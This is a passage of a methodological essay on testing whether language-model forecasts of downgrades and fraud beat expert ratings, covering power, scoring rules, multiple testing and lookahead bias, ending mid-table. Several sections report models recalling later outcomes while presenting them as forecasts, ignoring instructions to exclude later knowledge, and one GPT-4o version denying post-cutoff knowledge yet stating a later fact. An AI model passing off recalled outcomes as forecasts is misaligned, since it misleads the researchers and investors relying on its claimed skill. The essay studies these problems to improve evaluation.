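A letter grade leaves out some of what the analysts know. S&P's analysts may give two companies the same BBB rating but say in their commentary that one is much weaker. A model that reads the commentary would then improve the forecast using only what the analysts already knew. An investor who only wants a better forecast can take c at face value, but anyone who claims that the raters missed something needs finer controls, such as the outlook and a second agency's rating. If adding Moody's rating to S&P's improves the forecast as much as adding the model does, the model is a useful second opinion, but there is no sign that it has found anything ordinary analysts couldn't.

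### An invented example

Take 1,000 companies, of which S&P downgrades 100 within a year. A model flags 100 companies as worse than their ratings suggest. S&P downgrades 18 of those and 82 of the other 900, or 18% against 9.1%. If flags and downgrades were unrelated, the difference between the two shares would have a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/100 + 1/900)) = 0.032

The observed difference of 0.089 is 2.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large about once in 200 tries, so most readers would accept this as a success.

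Now suppose that all the flagged companies belong to one weak grade:

| Group | Companies | Downgrades | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grade, flagged | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Weak grade, not flagged | 200 | 33 | 16.5% |
| All other grades, not flagged | 700 | 49 | 7% |

The totals haven't changed, but S&P downgrades 17% of all companies in the weak grade. Within that grade, it downgrades flagged companies only 1.5 percentage points more often than the others, and z falls to 0.3. The model has identified companies that the rating already showed were weak. Comparing companies within a grade can also strengthen a result. If the 100 flagged companies came from a grade where S&P normally downgrades 7%, 18 downgrades would be more than four standard errors above the expected number.

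### Rare outcomes and statistical power

A sample of 1,000 is about right for detecting a doubling of risk from a base rate of 10%. If the risk really doubles, the test would detect it about four times out of five (roughly 80% power).

If fraud comes to light at 1% of companies a year, the same sample contains about 10 cases. If the model's flags again double the risk, about 2 of those cases will be among the 100 flagged companies, and the expected z is only about 0.9. Random flags would catch two or more of the 10 cases about a quarter of the time. For 80% power, the test needs about 8,600 company-years if the researcher tests only for higher risk among flagged companies, and about 10,900 if the test allows for a difference in either direction. A study of 1,000 companies with no significant result is therefore very weak evidence against the model, because it would usually miss a real doubling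 of fraud risk. The calculation also assumes the record of fraud is complete, although some frauds never come to light.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if each company-year were independent. The same companies appear year after year, and downgrades cluster in bad years, so a model that did well in one recession has arguably passed one test rather than hundreds. Standard errors clustered by company and year correct part of this problem, but they work poorly when the data cover only a few years.

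Agreement between the model and the rater increases the required sample further, because the incremental regression estimates c only from the part of M that E doesn't explain. If M and E correlate at 0.8, that part is 36% of M's variance, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1 / 0.36, or 2.8. The fraud test then needs about 30,000 company-years. Letting the model see the expert rating increases the required sample even more.

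Using the model's full range of scores often gives a test more statistical power than using a yes-or-no flag, which treats a company just over the cutoff the same as one far beyond it. But Billakanti and Shin found that converting economic indicators into yes-or-no warnings improved their recession forecasts, probably because only unusually bad readings matter. Claims about language models are usually about extreme disagreements too, so a flag is a reasonable choice if the researcher sets the cutoff before seeing the outcomes. Billakanti and Shin set their cutoffs from data up to 1989 and kept them for every later year.

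### Precision, recall, AUC and the Brier score

The share of correct answers is a poor measure for rare events. In the invented example, the model is correct for 836 of the 1,000 companies, while someone who never predicted a downgrade would have been correct for 900.

Precision is the share of flagged companies for which the outcome occurs, and recall is the share of companies with the outcome that the model flagged. Both are 18% in the downgrade example, because the model flagged 100 companies, S&P downgraded 100, and 18 companies were in both groups. In the fraud example, recall is still 18% but precision is only 1.8%. Precision is hard to interpret without the base rate. In the downgrade example, 18% is nearly double the base rate of 10% for all companies, but barely above the 17% for the weak grade. Recall is easy to inflate, since a model that flags every company has a recall of 100%.

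AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect scores give 1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a case, and it hardly depends on the base rate. It is 0.54 in both the downgrade and fraud examples, though their precision differs by a factor of ten.

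That makes AUC useful for comparing rankings but misleading about false alarms. With typical score distributions, a score with an AUC of 0.90 might catch 78% of frauds while flagging 15% of clean companies. Among 10,000 companies with a 1% fraud rate, it would catch 78 frauds and raise 1,485 false alarms, a precision of 5%.

Agreeing with the rater also raises a model's AUC, so a model that copied S&P's grades would have a high AUC for defaults. A fairer measure is the AUC within each grade, or the increase in AUC from adding M to a forecast that already uses E. Within the weak grade of the invented example, the AUC is 0.51.

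Billakanti and Shin prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cutoff for a flag changes. This measure gives more weight to false alarms. Random guessing scores the base rate, which was 0.086 in their data because 36 of the 420 months were in recession. Their three-month forecast scored 0.718, compared with 0.501 for a similar model that used the original indicators. Scores for different outcomes aren't comparable because the base rates differ. A score of 0.12 would be close to worthless for downgrades with a base rate around 10%, but quite impressive for fraud with a base rate of 1%.

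These measures test only how companies are ranked, whereas the Brier score tests the probabilities themselves. It is the average of (p − Y)², where p is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. For rare events, almost any cautious forecast gets a score that looks good. Giving every company a 1% chance of fraud scores 0.0099 when the base rate is 1%. A model that correctly doubled the probability for the flagged companies would improve on that by only 0.07%.

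A forecast should therefore be compared with one that always states the base rate. Billakanti and Shin's twelve-month recession forecast scored 0.087, slightly worse than the 0.078 from stating the actual recession rate of 8.6% every month. This comparison is a little harsh, since nobody knew the exact rate in advance. The forecast did score much better than 0.25, the result of always saying 50%, which Billakanti and Shin describe as a useful upper bound. It also ranked months far better than chance, with a precision-recall area of 0.398, even though its probabilities scored no better than a constant forecast.

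Splitting the Brier score by outcome shows that the warning-based forecast was better at catching recessions than the machine-learning forecast, but overstated the risk somewhat more during expansions. At three months ahead, it scored 0.222 during recessions, compared with 0.513 for the machine-learning forecast, and 0.031 during expansions, compared with 0.015. The two scores need to be read together, since a forecaster who always said 100% would score a perfect zero during recessions.

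The logarithmic score, which Clements and Harvey also use, is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between small probabilities. The penalty is −log(p) when the event happens and −log(1 − p) when it doesn't. If a fraud comes to light, the penalty is 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1% and 3.9 for a forecast of 2%, while the Brier penalties are nearly equal at 0.998 and 0.960. A forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs. This is a problem with language models that answer "0%", so the researcher needs to set a minimum probability in advance.

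### Trying many prompts and models

Every choice so far gives a researcher another chance to find a significant result by luck. Testing every combination of four prompts, three models, two horizons and two outcomes takes 48 tests. If the models' judgments contain no information and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05 / 48, or about 0.001. The invented downgrade result, with z = 2.8, has a p-value of about 0.005. That would be convincing if it were the only test, but as the best of 48 results it misses the corrected threshold, even before anyone looks at the grades.

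Holm's version is less strict and equally valid. Suppose a researcher tests four outcomes and gets p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. The smallest has to be below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and it is. The second has to be below 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167, and it is. The third has to be below 0.05 / 2 = 0.025, but it is 0.030, so the procedure stops with two findings, one more than Bonferroni would have kept.

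Both corrections are stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, for example when four prompts contain nearly the same question. A researcher can instead shuffle the model's scores among companies with the same grade and year, rerun all 48 tests, and record the largest z. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how large the best result tends to be by luck. Better still, the researcher can run fewer tests, for example by averaging the scores across prompts and models into one M before looking at any outcomes.

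Freedom to choose models and prompts can produce false findings. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) replicated 37 text-labeling tasks from published social science research with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Among hypotheses where the true labels showed no effect, 94.4% came out statistically significant with at least one combination of model and prompt. Even without deliberate manipulation, the strongest models tested led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, more often through missed effects than false positives. Those models are now old, and labeling text isn't forecasting, so the exact rates don't apply to forecasts by current models. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

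*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024) shows how much the result of an encompassing test can depend on the prompt. Yang used GPT-3.5, already well behind the best models of the time, to predict returns on 10,000 personal loans, and tested whether its forecasts added to those of a conventional machine-learning model rather than an expert's. Across seven prompts, the weight on GPT-3.5's forecast ranged from −0.6% to 5.2%. The weight was significant at the 1% level for all four prompts that included the machine-learning forecast, and not significant for the three that left it out.

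Yang reports all seven prompts, which matters because the first three alone would have looked like a failure and the last alone like a success. With seven tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.7%, so a p-value just under 1% wouldn't pass, but four significant results out of seven are unlikely to be luck. A bigger worry is that the test forces the two weights to add up to 1, which gave even a random model some weight in the derivation above. The near-zero weights for the first three prompts suggest that this restriction did little harm here, so GPT-3.5 probably did add something, though not much.

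Correcting for multiple tests also makes real signals harder to detect. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested AI agents that run the whole search themselves on simulated monthly returns, some with a weak predictor and some with none. When Liu told three commercial agents to report a success only if it passed a 5% test that accounted for every specification they had tried, their false positive rates fell to between 0% and 3%. But they also missed more real signals. Detection of a predictor that explained 1% of the variation in returns fell from 74% to 45% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 59% to 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Both are recent models, so better AI doesn't remove this trade-off.

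Setting aside data that nobody touches until the end avoids some of this problem. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a system in which an AI proposes trading strategies, registers each hypothesis before testing it and can use the final test data only once. It also describes an experiment in which a researcher named Gençay planted among the candidates a strategy with access to future prices. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk, was 35, while real funds rarely exceed 3. It passed two standard statistical checks for overfitting because such checks guard against lucky results, and its results came from leaked information.

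## How knowledge of later events inflates a backtest

Like the strategy Gençay planted, a language model in a backtest can have access to the future, but nobody has to arrange it. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after an accounting fraud, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. If a model from 2026 is asked whether it would have flagged them, it will very likely answer yes and give good reasons, such as Enron's off-balance-sheet partnerships, that it learned from articles written after the collapse. A model with no skill at spotting fraud could give the same answer if it had been trained on those articles, so the answer doesn't show whether the model has that skill.

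The researcher wants the answer that the model would have given if its training had stopped on the forecast date, but can only observe the answer of a model trained on later data as well. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that, without further assumptions, the observed answer doesn't rule out any answer the earlier model could have given. If the observed answer is "high risk", the earlier model might have given the same answer, or it might have answered "low risk" and the later model is recalling the outcome. A wrong answer is no more informative, because the model may be imitating what people believed at the time. A researcher willing to assume how memory affects forecasts can learn more.

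They also offer a rule of thumb that a task is at risk if knowing what happened next would change an analyst's answer. Counting the words in a 2007 earnings call passes this test, but listing the risks in that call fails because anyone who knows about the 2008 crisis also knows which risks mattered. Grading a company's credit or honesty clearly fails too, even when every document the model reads has the right date.

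### What models remember

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, for the closing level of the S&P 500 share index on 8,488 trading days since 1990, giving it only the date. Its average error was 0.61%, and its answers implied the right direction for the day's move 80.6% of the time. For dates after the cutoff, the error was 16.9% and the direction was right 45.7% of the time.

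Small errors alone don't prove that a model remembers the index levels. When the prompt included the levels of the previous two days, the error for dates after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, nearly as low as for dates before it, because the index rarely moves far in a day. Only the model's accuracy in predicting the direction of the move still showed the difference, at 80.8% before the cutoff and 54.4% after it.

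GPT-4o reproduced share prices more accurately for large companies than for small ones. For month-end prices from 2014 to the cutoff, its average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. It got the direction right 79.5% of the time for the largest and 48.6% for the smallest, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models have probably memorized more.

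A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to how recent its training data is. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a version of GPT-4o whose responses denied any knowledge of events after October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since a November visit was already under discussion in October.

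The problem also returns each time someone reruns a test with a newer model. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) points out that events that happened after last year's models were trained appear in this year's training data. A study of 2022 bankruptcies that was clean with the original GPT-4 would be contaminated if repeated with a current model.

### Instructions to ignore later events

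A model told to use only what people knew at the time can still draw on later events. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2-70B the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's potential risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist yet, appeared in 12.2% of the answers. When the prompt told the model to consider only information up to the call, the term still appeared in 6.8%, a drop of less than half.

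Other leaks are harder to spot. The terms "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of answers about 2020, compared with 2.2% of answers about 2019 based on calls from 2018. Adding "supply chain" to the list raised the figures to 26.6% and 19.7%. A researcher who deleted every answer that mentioned COVID-19 would still keep some of these answers, and could not tell from the text of an answer about supply chains that the model had used knowledge of later events.

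Sarkar and Vafa also asked the model to pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies, again telling it to use only earlier information. In races won by 0.5% to 2%, which researchers usually treat as unpredictable, it was right 70% to 80% of the time. The model's memory of the results may not explain all of this accuracy. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, and if its editors updated them after the elections, the text could have revealed some winners.

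Whether a model follows an instruction to disregard later information depends on the instruction's wording and position. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for quarterly US economic growth from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use no information from after 2010. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, it had almost no effect. The model correctly classified growth as above or below 2.5% in 98.0% of the quarters after 2010, compared with 97.6% of the earlier ones. When the question repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was correct on 69% of the other 13.

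The stronger instruction changed the model's behavior but didn't produce a usable backtest. The refusals can't be scored, and the 69% could come from real forecasts or from recalled figures presented as forecasts. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before a given day, which is a reason to expect such instructions to fail.

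### Documents that contain later information

Even a model with no memory of an event can read about it if the backtest lets it search the web. Researchers usually try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. They set Google's filter to the date each question opened and collected 38,879 pages, a third of which contained information from after that date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence about the outcome, and for 41% a page revealed it directly. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

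Some pages had changed since publication, such as a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017 and included launches up to 2023. Others had old text next to new links, such as a 2016 article with a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. Some pages displayed the wrong date. A page can also reveal an outcome by not mentioning an event. If the question is whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a reader can infer the answer from a timeline of their conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war. A company profile from 2019 could reveal in any of these ways whether a scandal followed.

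El Lahib and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 93 questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. When given clean pages, it had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages and barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Leaky pages improved the score to 0.108. The effect across all questions would be smaller, because each of these 93 had at least one page that gave away the answer. About 46% of pages had leaks for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for 2025, so a search about a scandal from 2010 might return an even higher share of leaky pages.

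A search engine's ranking reflects what became important later, so search results can hint at later events even after the pages that mention them are removed. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the top results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

Databases of company figures can also contain later revisions. Paleka and colleagues cite work showing that Enron drastically restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A model tested "as of 2000" on the restated accounts receives figures that no analyst had in 2000. ESG raters sometimes rewrite their past scores too.

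### Cases chosen for how they ended

The choice of cases can reveal outcomes even if the model has no knowledge of later events and is given only authentic old documents. If a test consists of Enron, FTX and ten other famous frauds, a model that rates every company as risky gets a perfect score. Adding healthy companies helps only if they resemble the frauds. If the frauds were all fast-growing companies that journalists admired and the healthy ones were picked at random, a model could separate the groups by growth and publicity alone.

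A question can contain a clue to its answer because someone is asking it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is 2025 and that the question already has an answer can infer that the answer is no, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a request to judge an obscure company "as of 2018" suggests that something happened to it.

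Questions written from later news have a related flaw. News covers what happened, so these questions tend to be oddly specific, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such collection. The questions may also leave out failed companies, because journalists write little about a company after it closes. Someone using news to write questions about 2025 will rarely ask about the revenue of a company that shut down that January.

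Sarkar and Vafa describe a version of this problem in the training text. Suppose a developer trains a model only on old articles about companies that still exist. Small companies are more likely than large ones to close after a bad year, so these articles make small companies look healthier than they were. A model trained on them would be too optimistic about small companies, even though every article predates the forecast.

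### A test that supplies only a name and a date

These studies show that later knowledge gets in, but not how much of a particular forecast's success comes from it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, which they revised in June 2026, propose a test for this. They divide an outcome Y, such as tomorrow's return on a share, into a part that today's information X can predict and a surprise ε:

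Y = μ(X) + ε

An honest forecast can equal μ(X) at best. A model that has seen the outcome in training may instead forecast

μ(X) + γLε

Here L is how strongly the model has memorized this outcome, and γ is how much of its memory gets into its forecasts. Both are between 0 and 1. The model's expected squared error is (1 − γL)² times the variance of the surprise, so even strong memorization has no effect on the error if γ is zero. With γ at 0.5 and L at 0.8, the error falls by 64% without any improvement in skill.

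To measure L, Gao and colleagues give the model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or, if it doesn't recall, "unknown". Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers can read off the probabilities of these three answers. The recall score is

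R = P(up) + P(down)

A score near 1 means the model would give a direction, and a score near 0 means it would answer "unknown". Since the prompt contains no news, any real knowledge of the day's move must come from training.

Kodak, the former camera giant, is their most striking case. On 28 July 2020 it announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the company and the date 29 July 2020, Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest showed the model the loan headline and counted "good news" as a successful forecast, that success might therefore come from memory. The case doesn't prove that memory influenced the forecast, because the headline already reported that Kodak's shares had tripled, and a model with no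 memory of the event could also have called it good news.

The full test therefore uses 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The model rated each headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Gao and colleagues first checked whether the recall answers contained real information. P(up) − P(down), from the prompt with no news, predicted the day's return (t = 3.53). This relation came entirely from the half of cases with higher recall scores, as expected if it reflects memory.

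They then tested whether the headline ratings worked better where recall was stronger. On average, one step up in the rating, S, went with a 0.21% higher next-day return. Allowing that effect to vary with the recall score gave

return = 0.141S + 0.024R + 0.162(S × R) + company and date effects

The interaction term S × R tests for lookahead bias, and its coefficient is clearly positive (t = 3.64). One step in the rating corresponds to 0.14 percentage points when the model has no recall and 0.30 when it has full confidence in the direction. Each additional standard deviation of recall adds 0.067 points to the effect of one step, about a third of the overall effect.

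Gao and colleagues don't estimate how much of the forecasting success is false, but a rough estimate can be made from their numbers. If the whole interaction comes from memory, then at the average recall score of 0.414, memory contributed about 0.162 × 0.414 = 0.067 points to the average effect of 0.21, again about a third.

They repeated the exercise with a task in which memory should matter less. They gave the model the first 1,000 words of earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 and had it predict changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 to +1. A prediction one point higher was associated with capital spending that was 0.55 percentage points higher, as a share of assets, two quarters later. This association was again stronger when recall was higher, though the interaction was only just significant (t = 2.01). One standard deviation more recall added 0.065 percentage points, or 12% of the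 overall effect.

The model rarely showed strong recall of capital spending. The average recall score was 0.028, and 96% of scores were below 0.2. One exception was Amazon in the third quarter of 2020, when its spending rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of assets and the model gave a probability of 0.97 that it had risen. By the same rough calculation as for returns, memory accounts for less than 3% of the average effect. Lookahead bias can therefore be large in one task and small in another, even with the same model.

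### What the test assumes and can miss

The model should have no memory of events after its training cutoff, so Gao and colleagues reran the test on 7,568 headlines from 2024. The recall score fell to nearly zero for every company, and the interaction was no longer significant (t = 1.06). They take this as confirmation that memory had caused the earlier interaction. The headline ratings still predicted returns, and a rating one step higher now predicted a return 0.44 points higher, twice the difference before the cutoff. Some of the model's ability to read headlines therefore doesn't depend on remembering what happened.

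The collapse of the recall score is convincing evidence that it measures exposure during training. The vanished interaction is much weaker evidence, because the scores were all practically zero and barely varied. In 2024 one standard deviation of the score was about 0.000006. The estimated interaction per standard deviation was 0.058 points, close to the 0.067 from before the cutoff but far less precise, so the result can't show that the effect went away.

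In the capital-spending data from after the cutoff, tiny differences in the model's leaning toward "up" or "down" significantly predicted later spending (t = 2.98), although the model could not have seen the outcomes. The recall question evidently picks up something besides memory. One likely reason is that this regression compares different companies within an industry, and the model may lean slightly toward "up" for companies that always invest heavily. The main test compares each company with itself over time, which should remove most of that problem.

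Fame is one possible explanation. Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, which covers the May 2026 version, notes that days with high recall scores also tend to involve large companies, crises and heavy news coverage. Headlines might move prices more on such days for reasons unrelated to the model. The test assumes that surprises are no larger where recall is strong, but Kodak's 318% jump is memorable because it was so large. He suggests repeating the recall question with wrong dates and wrong companies. If the interaction depends on memory of a particular day, it should then disappear.

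The recall question also differs from the forecasting question. A model might correctly report what happened on a given day without that information affecting how it rates a headline. It might also answer "unknown" when given only a date but recall the outcome when given a headline, in which case the test would miss the leak.

Very strong leaks can also go undetected. In his example, a model remembers half the outcomes perfectly and forecasts the other half without hindsight. Both sets of forecasts move one for one with the outcomes, the remembered ones exactly and the others on average. The interaction is therefore zero, even though half the forecasts are remembered outcomes.

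The June 2026 version rules this case out by assuming that γ is below 1. It also assumes that forecasts and outcomes become more strongly related as recall rises. This second assumption is doubtful for daily returns, which are mostly surprise. If the predictable part of returns has 1% of the variance of the surprise, the paper's formula implies that the relation is strongest when γL is about 0.09 and weakens as γL rises further. A positive interaction is therefore a reason to distrust a backtest, but an interaction of zero doesn't rule out that recall inflated the results.

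Recall also declines before the official cutoff. In slides by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the average recall score for headlines fell from 0.88 for 2020 to 0.39 for 2021, 0.18 for 2022 and 0.016 for 2023, the last year before the cutoff. Perhaps the training data contained little writing that looked back on 2023. If so, this kind of recall would inflate a backtest on 2023 less than one on 2020, though both years fall within the training period.

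### Comparing results before and after the cutoff

A simpler check is to run the same model on events from before and after its cutoff. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) did this with simulated trading in five shares: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. Each model ran a team of trading agents that chose a new portfolio every month, from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. Buying and holding the five shares returned about 25% in each period. The table shows by how many percentage points each strategy beat or trailed that return.

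| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The results are consistent with lookahead bias. The Llama and DeepSeek models, whose training data included 2021, did far better in that year than in the other test period. Pitinf-Large, a commercial model with a knowledge cutoff of January 2020, did about equally well in both periods, as did two smaller models from the same family.

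But the random trades, which can't benefit from memory, also did 10 points worse in 2024, so memory may not explain all of the models' decline of 15 to 22 points. With only five shares and six monthly decisions in each period, luck could account for a good part of it. DeepSeek's cutoff is July 2024, so its training data may include some of its second period. Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept and recommends at least 20 to 30 shares and four or more periods. Benhenda also argues that the bias is stronger in larger standard models, but the larger Llama model declined less than the smaller one.

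As Sarkar and Vafa point out, any comparison of two periods is weakened by the possibility that one is harder to predict. A model's training data also contains less background on events long after its cutoff, which would lower its score on them even if leakage had not inflated its earlier scores. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) therefore defines the inflation as the difference in score between two models that are identical except that only one was trained on the later text.

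Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but some small research models come in a separate version for each year. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares how the latest version and one trained only up to the year before a headline rate that headline. In a family of models with 4 billion parameters, the difference between the two ratings predicted returns even after accounting for the earlier version's rating (t = 10.98). Memory of later events is a more likely explanation than better training, because the versions without later knowledge had not improved since 2014.

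A backtest may identify the better of two models even when it greatly overstates how good both are. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, ranked eleven models once by their results before the cutoff and once by their results after it. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.78.

### Why a scandal may leak more than a share price

None of these studies measured how well models recall corporate or charity scandals, but models probably recall scandals better than daily returns. Few people write about one day's move in an ordinary share, whereas a famous fraud produces years of articles, court documents and books that repeat the company's name. A model wouldn't need a date to recall the outcome, so every supposed forecast from before the exposure would be contaminated. But if an obscure charity's scandal got only two local news stories, models could recall it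 as poorly as GPT-4o recalled the prices of small companies.

If a model can't recall how a share moved on a given day, we learn nothing about the move. But if it recalls nothing bad about a famous company, we have good evidence that no major scandal came to light before the model's training cutoff. If the Gao, Jiang and Yan test were adapted to scandals, the cases with low recall would therefore not be a clean comparison group.

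Knowing about one scandal may also change how a model rates similar organizations. A model trained on text about FTX's 2022 collapse may distrust any exchange that lends customer money to a related firm. That distrust would be useful in a live forecast, but in a backtest set in 2021 it's hindsight. Hiding FTX's name wouldn't remove it.

These leaks especially distort a test of the gap, because the model's judgment benefits from hindsight while the expert rating stays as published. The largest gaps then appear at the companies where scandals followed. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies with 10 frauds, a model whose 100 flagged companies were twice as likely as the others to be frauds had an expected result only 0.9 standard errors above chance. A model with no skill that recalls six of the frauds and picks its other 94 flags at random has an expected result 5.7 standard errors above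 chance. If it recalls only two, the expected result is 1.9, about twice that of the skilled model.

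## Ways to keep later knowledge out of the test

The simplest way to stop a model from recalling a later event, such as Enron's fraud, is masking, which means removing names, dates or other identifying details from a text before the model judges it. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment*, tested masking on news headlines with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They replaced each company's name, and up to 20 of its products and services, with "Blahblahblah". They then asked GPT-3.5 to rate the headline as good, bad or uncertain news for the share price.

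Glasserman and Lin expected a company's name to affect a model's answer in two ways. Suppose a headline announces that Google will report its earnings tomorrow, which is neither good nor bad news, and the results turn out to be poor. A model that has memorized those results might classify the headline as bad news, which is lookahead bias. A model that has learned only that Google generally did well that year might classify it as good news. Glasserman and Lin call this second error the distraction effect, a term that covers every way in which general knowledge of a company interferes with reading the text. Some of that knowledge predates the headline, so distraction can affect live forecasts too.

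Glasserman and Lin simulated a trader who bought shares after good news, bet against them after bad news, and held each position for about a day. On 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about S&P 500 companies, the average daily return up to GPT-3.5's training cutoff was 0.107% with real company names and 0.138% with masked names (p = 0.017). On a second set of headlines, mostly about smaller companies, the returns were 0.251% and 0.310% (p = 0.066). Memory of later prices should have raised returns with the real names. Because those returns were lower, Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction reduced returns more than hindsight raised them.

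One of their examples suggests that this conclusion depends on the forecast horizon. GPT-3.5 rated a headline reporting that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion as bad news for Allergan when the names were visible, but as good news when Allergan's name was masked. Allergan's shares promptly rose 6%, so the masked answer was right. Six months later the deal collapsed, and the shares fell 15%. If the unmasked answer reflected training data about the collapse, that information made the one-day forecast wrong but would have made a six-month forecast right. Scandals and downgrades take months or years to arrive, so hindsight is more likely to inflate a model's accuracy in tests that predict them.

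Replacing words also leaves clues. In a headline about Microsoft, the program hid "Xbox" but left "Halo Infinite", a Microsoft game. A more thorough method, entity neutering, has one language model remove identifying terms and paraphrase the text until a second model can't recognize the company. In a test on more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the company from the rewritten text no more often than chance. For articles where the second model couldn't recognize the company, sentiment scores from the original and rewritten versions agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

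The developers treat the remaining difference in predictive power as an upper limit on lookahead bias. That holds only if knowing the company doesn't also distract the model and make its reading worse, and Glasserman and Lin found that it did. The effects of hindsight and distraction can cancel out, so the difference could be small even when both are substantial. Rewriting can also remove useful content, and *Anonymization and Information Loss* found that on earnings calls this loss did more damage than lookahead bias.

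A more basic limitation of masking is that it can't test a model's opinion of a named organization. If a user asks a model what it thinks of a charity, the name is the entire input. The name also lets the model draw on lawsuits and press reports from before the forecast date, which may be what the raters missed. *Epistemic Blinding* describes a test in which a model ranked S&P 500 companies as investments from their data. Revealing the ticker symbols changed 7 of the top 20. Useful knowledge, fame and hindsight could each explain such a change, and masking removes all three. A masked test can still show whether a model finds something in a document that the rater overlooked.

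### Models that stop at a date

A model can't recall a scandal that happened after all its training text was written. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces two series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each version after the first is the previous year's model trained further on newer text. Old text is scarce, so the 1999 versions had only 7 billion tokens of training text, which ChronoBERT's training repeated more than 70 times.

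To predict returns, He and colleagues had each model convert headlines into lists of numbers, called embeddings, then fitted a separate statistical model to them. From 2008 to July 2023, ChronoBERT performed about as well as Llama 3.1, a much larger Meta model whose training included later text. They conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this setting. That seems right for embeddings, but the study didn't test written opinions, which ChronoBERT can't produce because it doesn't generate text. When Gao and colleagues had a model rate headlines directly, they found clear signs of lookahead bias using their recall test.

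Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens and saved a version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from the 2024 version and other small models.

| Model | Date-limited | Average of seven tests | Easy science questions | Everyday physical reasoning |
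|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | Yes | 48.9 | 52.5 | 66.5 |
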